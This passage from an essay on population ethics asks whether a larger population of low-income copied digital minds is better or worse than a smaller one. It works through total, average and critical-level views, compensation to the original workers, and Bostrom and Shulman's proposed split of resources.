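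If a life on an income that covers only running costs is worse than no life at all, the smaller population is the better outcome in every row. The larger population is better in every row if its members' welfare is above 10, which is possible for minds built to be very happy on very little. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility that mass-produced minds could benefit from resources far more efficiently than humans do. For ordinary emulations, the answer depends on a welfare level that nobody can measure yet.

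Philosophers don't even agree that ordinary human lives have welfare above zero. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* contrasts Derek Parfit, who was inclined to think that the good in all of history would outweigh the bad, with David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life. On Benatar's view, both populations are bad, and the larger one is presumably worse.

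The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. As *Population Ethics* explains, the total view implies that any world, however good, is worse than one with a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living.

In the numerical example, the larger population can't always contain enough minds to make up for their lower welfare. There are 25 minds with an income of 1 for every mind with an income of 5, and better technology multiplies both populations equally. This is why the larger population is worse on the total view when its members' welfare is only 0.2. But the ratio depends on the share of output that goes to fixed resources. If that share were a constant 5% instead of half, there would be about 95 trillion minds at the lower income for every one at the higher. The larger population would then be better on the total view even if its members'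 welfare were only very slightly above zero.

The other views avoid this conclusion but have other unwelcome implications. On the average view, adding miserable minds is an improvement if everyone else is even more miserable, and adding a very happy mind makes things worse if the others are slightly happier. With a critical level of 3, a world of 100 million minds with a welfare of 2 would score −100 million, making it worse than an empty world even though every life in it is worth living.

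Short-lived copies complicate the comparison further. On the total view, ten minds that run for a year each count the same as one mind that runs for ten years, if the years are equally good. A critical-level view applied to whole lives subtracts a fixed amount for each life, so it subtracts ten times as much for the ten short-lived minds. It therefore matters whether the end of a copy is a death or is closer to a forgotten evening, as in Hanson's comparison.

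### Whose loss counts?

These comparisons leave out resource owners and who was there first. The next table includes both, and assumes that the original workers own no property and that other people own the resources.

| Group | Yearly income before copying | With an endowment of 80 | With no endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1 million workers | 10 each | 5 each | 1 each |
| New minds | None exist | 5 each for 3 million | 1 each for 99 million |
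| Resource owners | 10 million in total | 20 million in total | 100 million in total |

If we count only the people who existed before the copying, the case against the larger population is weaker than it looks. Removing the endowment requirement costs the original workers a total of 4 million a year and brings the owners another 80 million. The owners could compensate the workers in full with a twentieth of their gain. If they don't, the workers lose four-fifths of their income and the gains go to richer people.

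Governments often fail to make such deals, as Hanson admitted in 1994, because they have trouble identifying the losers. In a footnote to his proposal for a tax on copies, he concedes that, if we count each copy separately, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. A tax on resource rent would avoid this.

The endowment rule also prevents 96 million minds from existing. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argues that strict limits on population give abundance to people who already exist and the worst possible poverty to those who don't yet. But someone who never exists isn't poor, and philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. Some think creating happy lives doesn't improve the world, while creating miserable ones makes it worse. On that view, preventing the 96 million lives is no loss if they would have been good and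 a benefit if they would have been bad.

People who are unsure which view is right might prefer a compromise. Bostrom and Shulman consider giving 99.99% of resources to minds that benefit from them most efficiently and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving those minds everything. They think the split could also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy very rich.

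A similar compromise is possible in the numerical example. With 100 million minds, paying each original worker another 4 a year would restore their income to 5 and take only 2% of total output. The 99 million new minds would still have an income of 1, which only covers their running costs, so the compromise is attractive only if life at that income is worth living.
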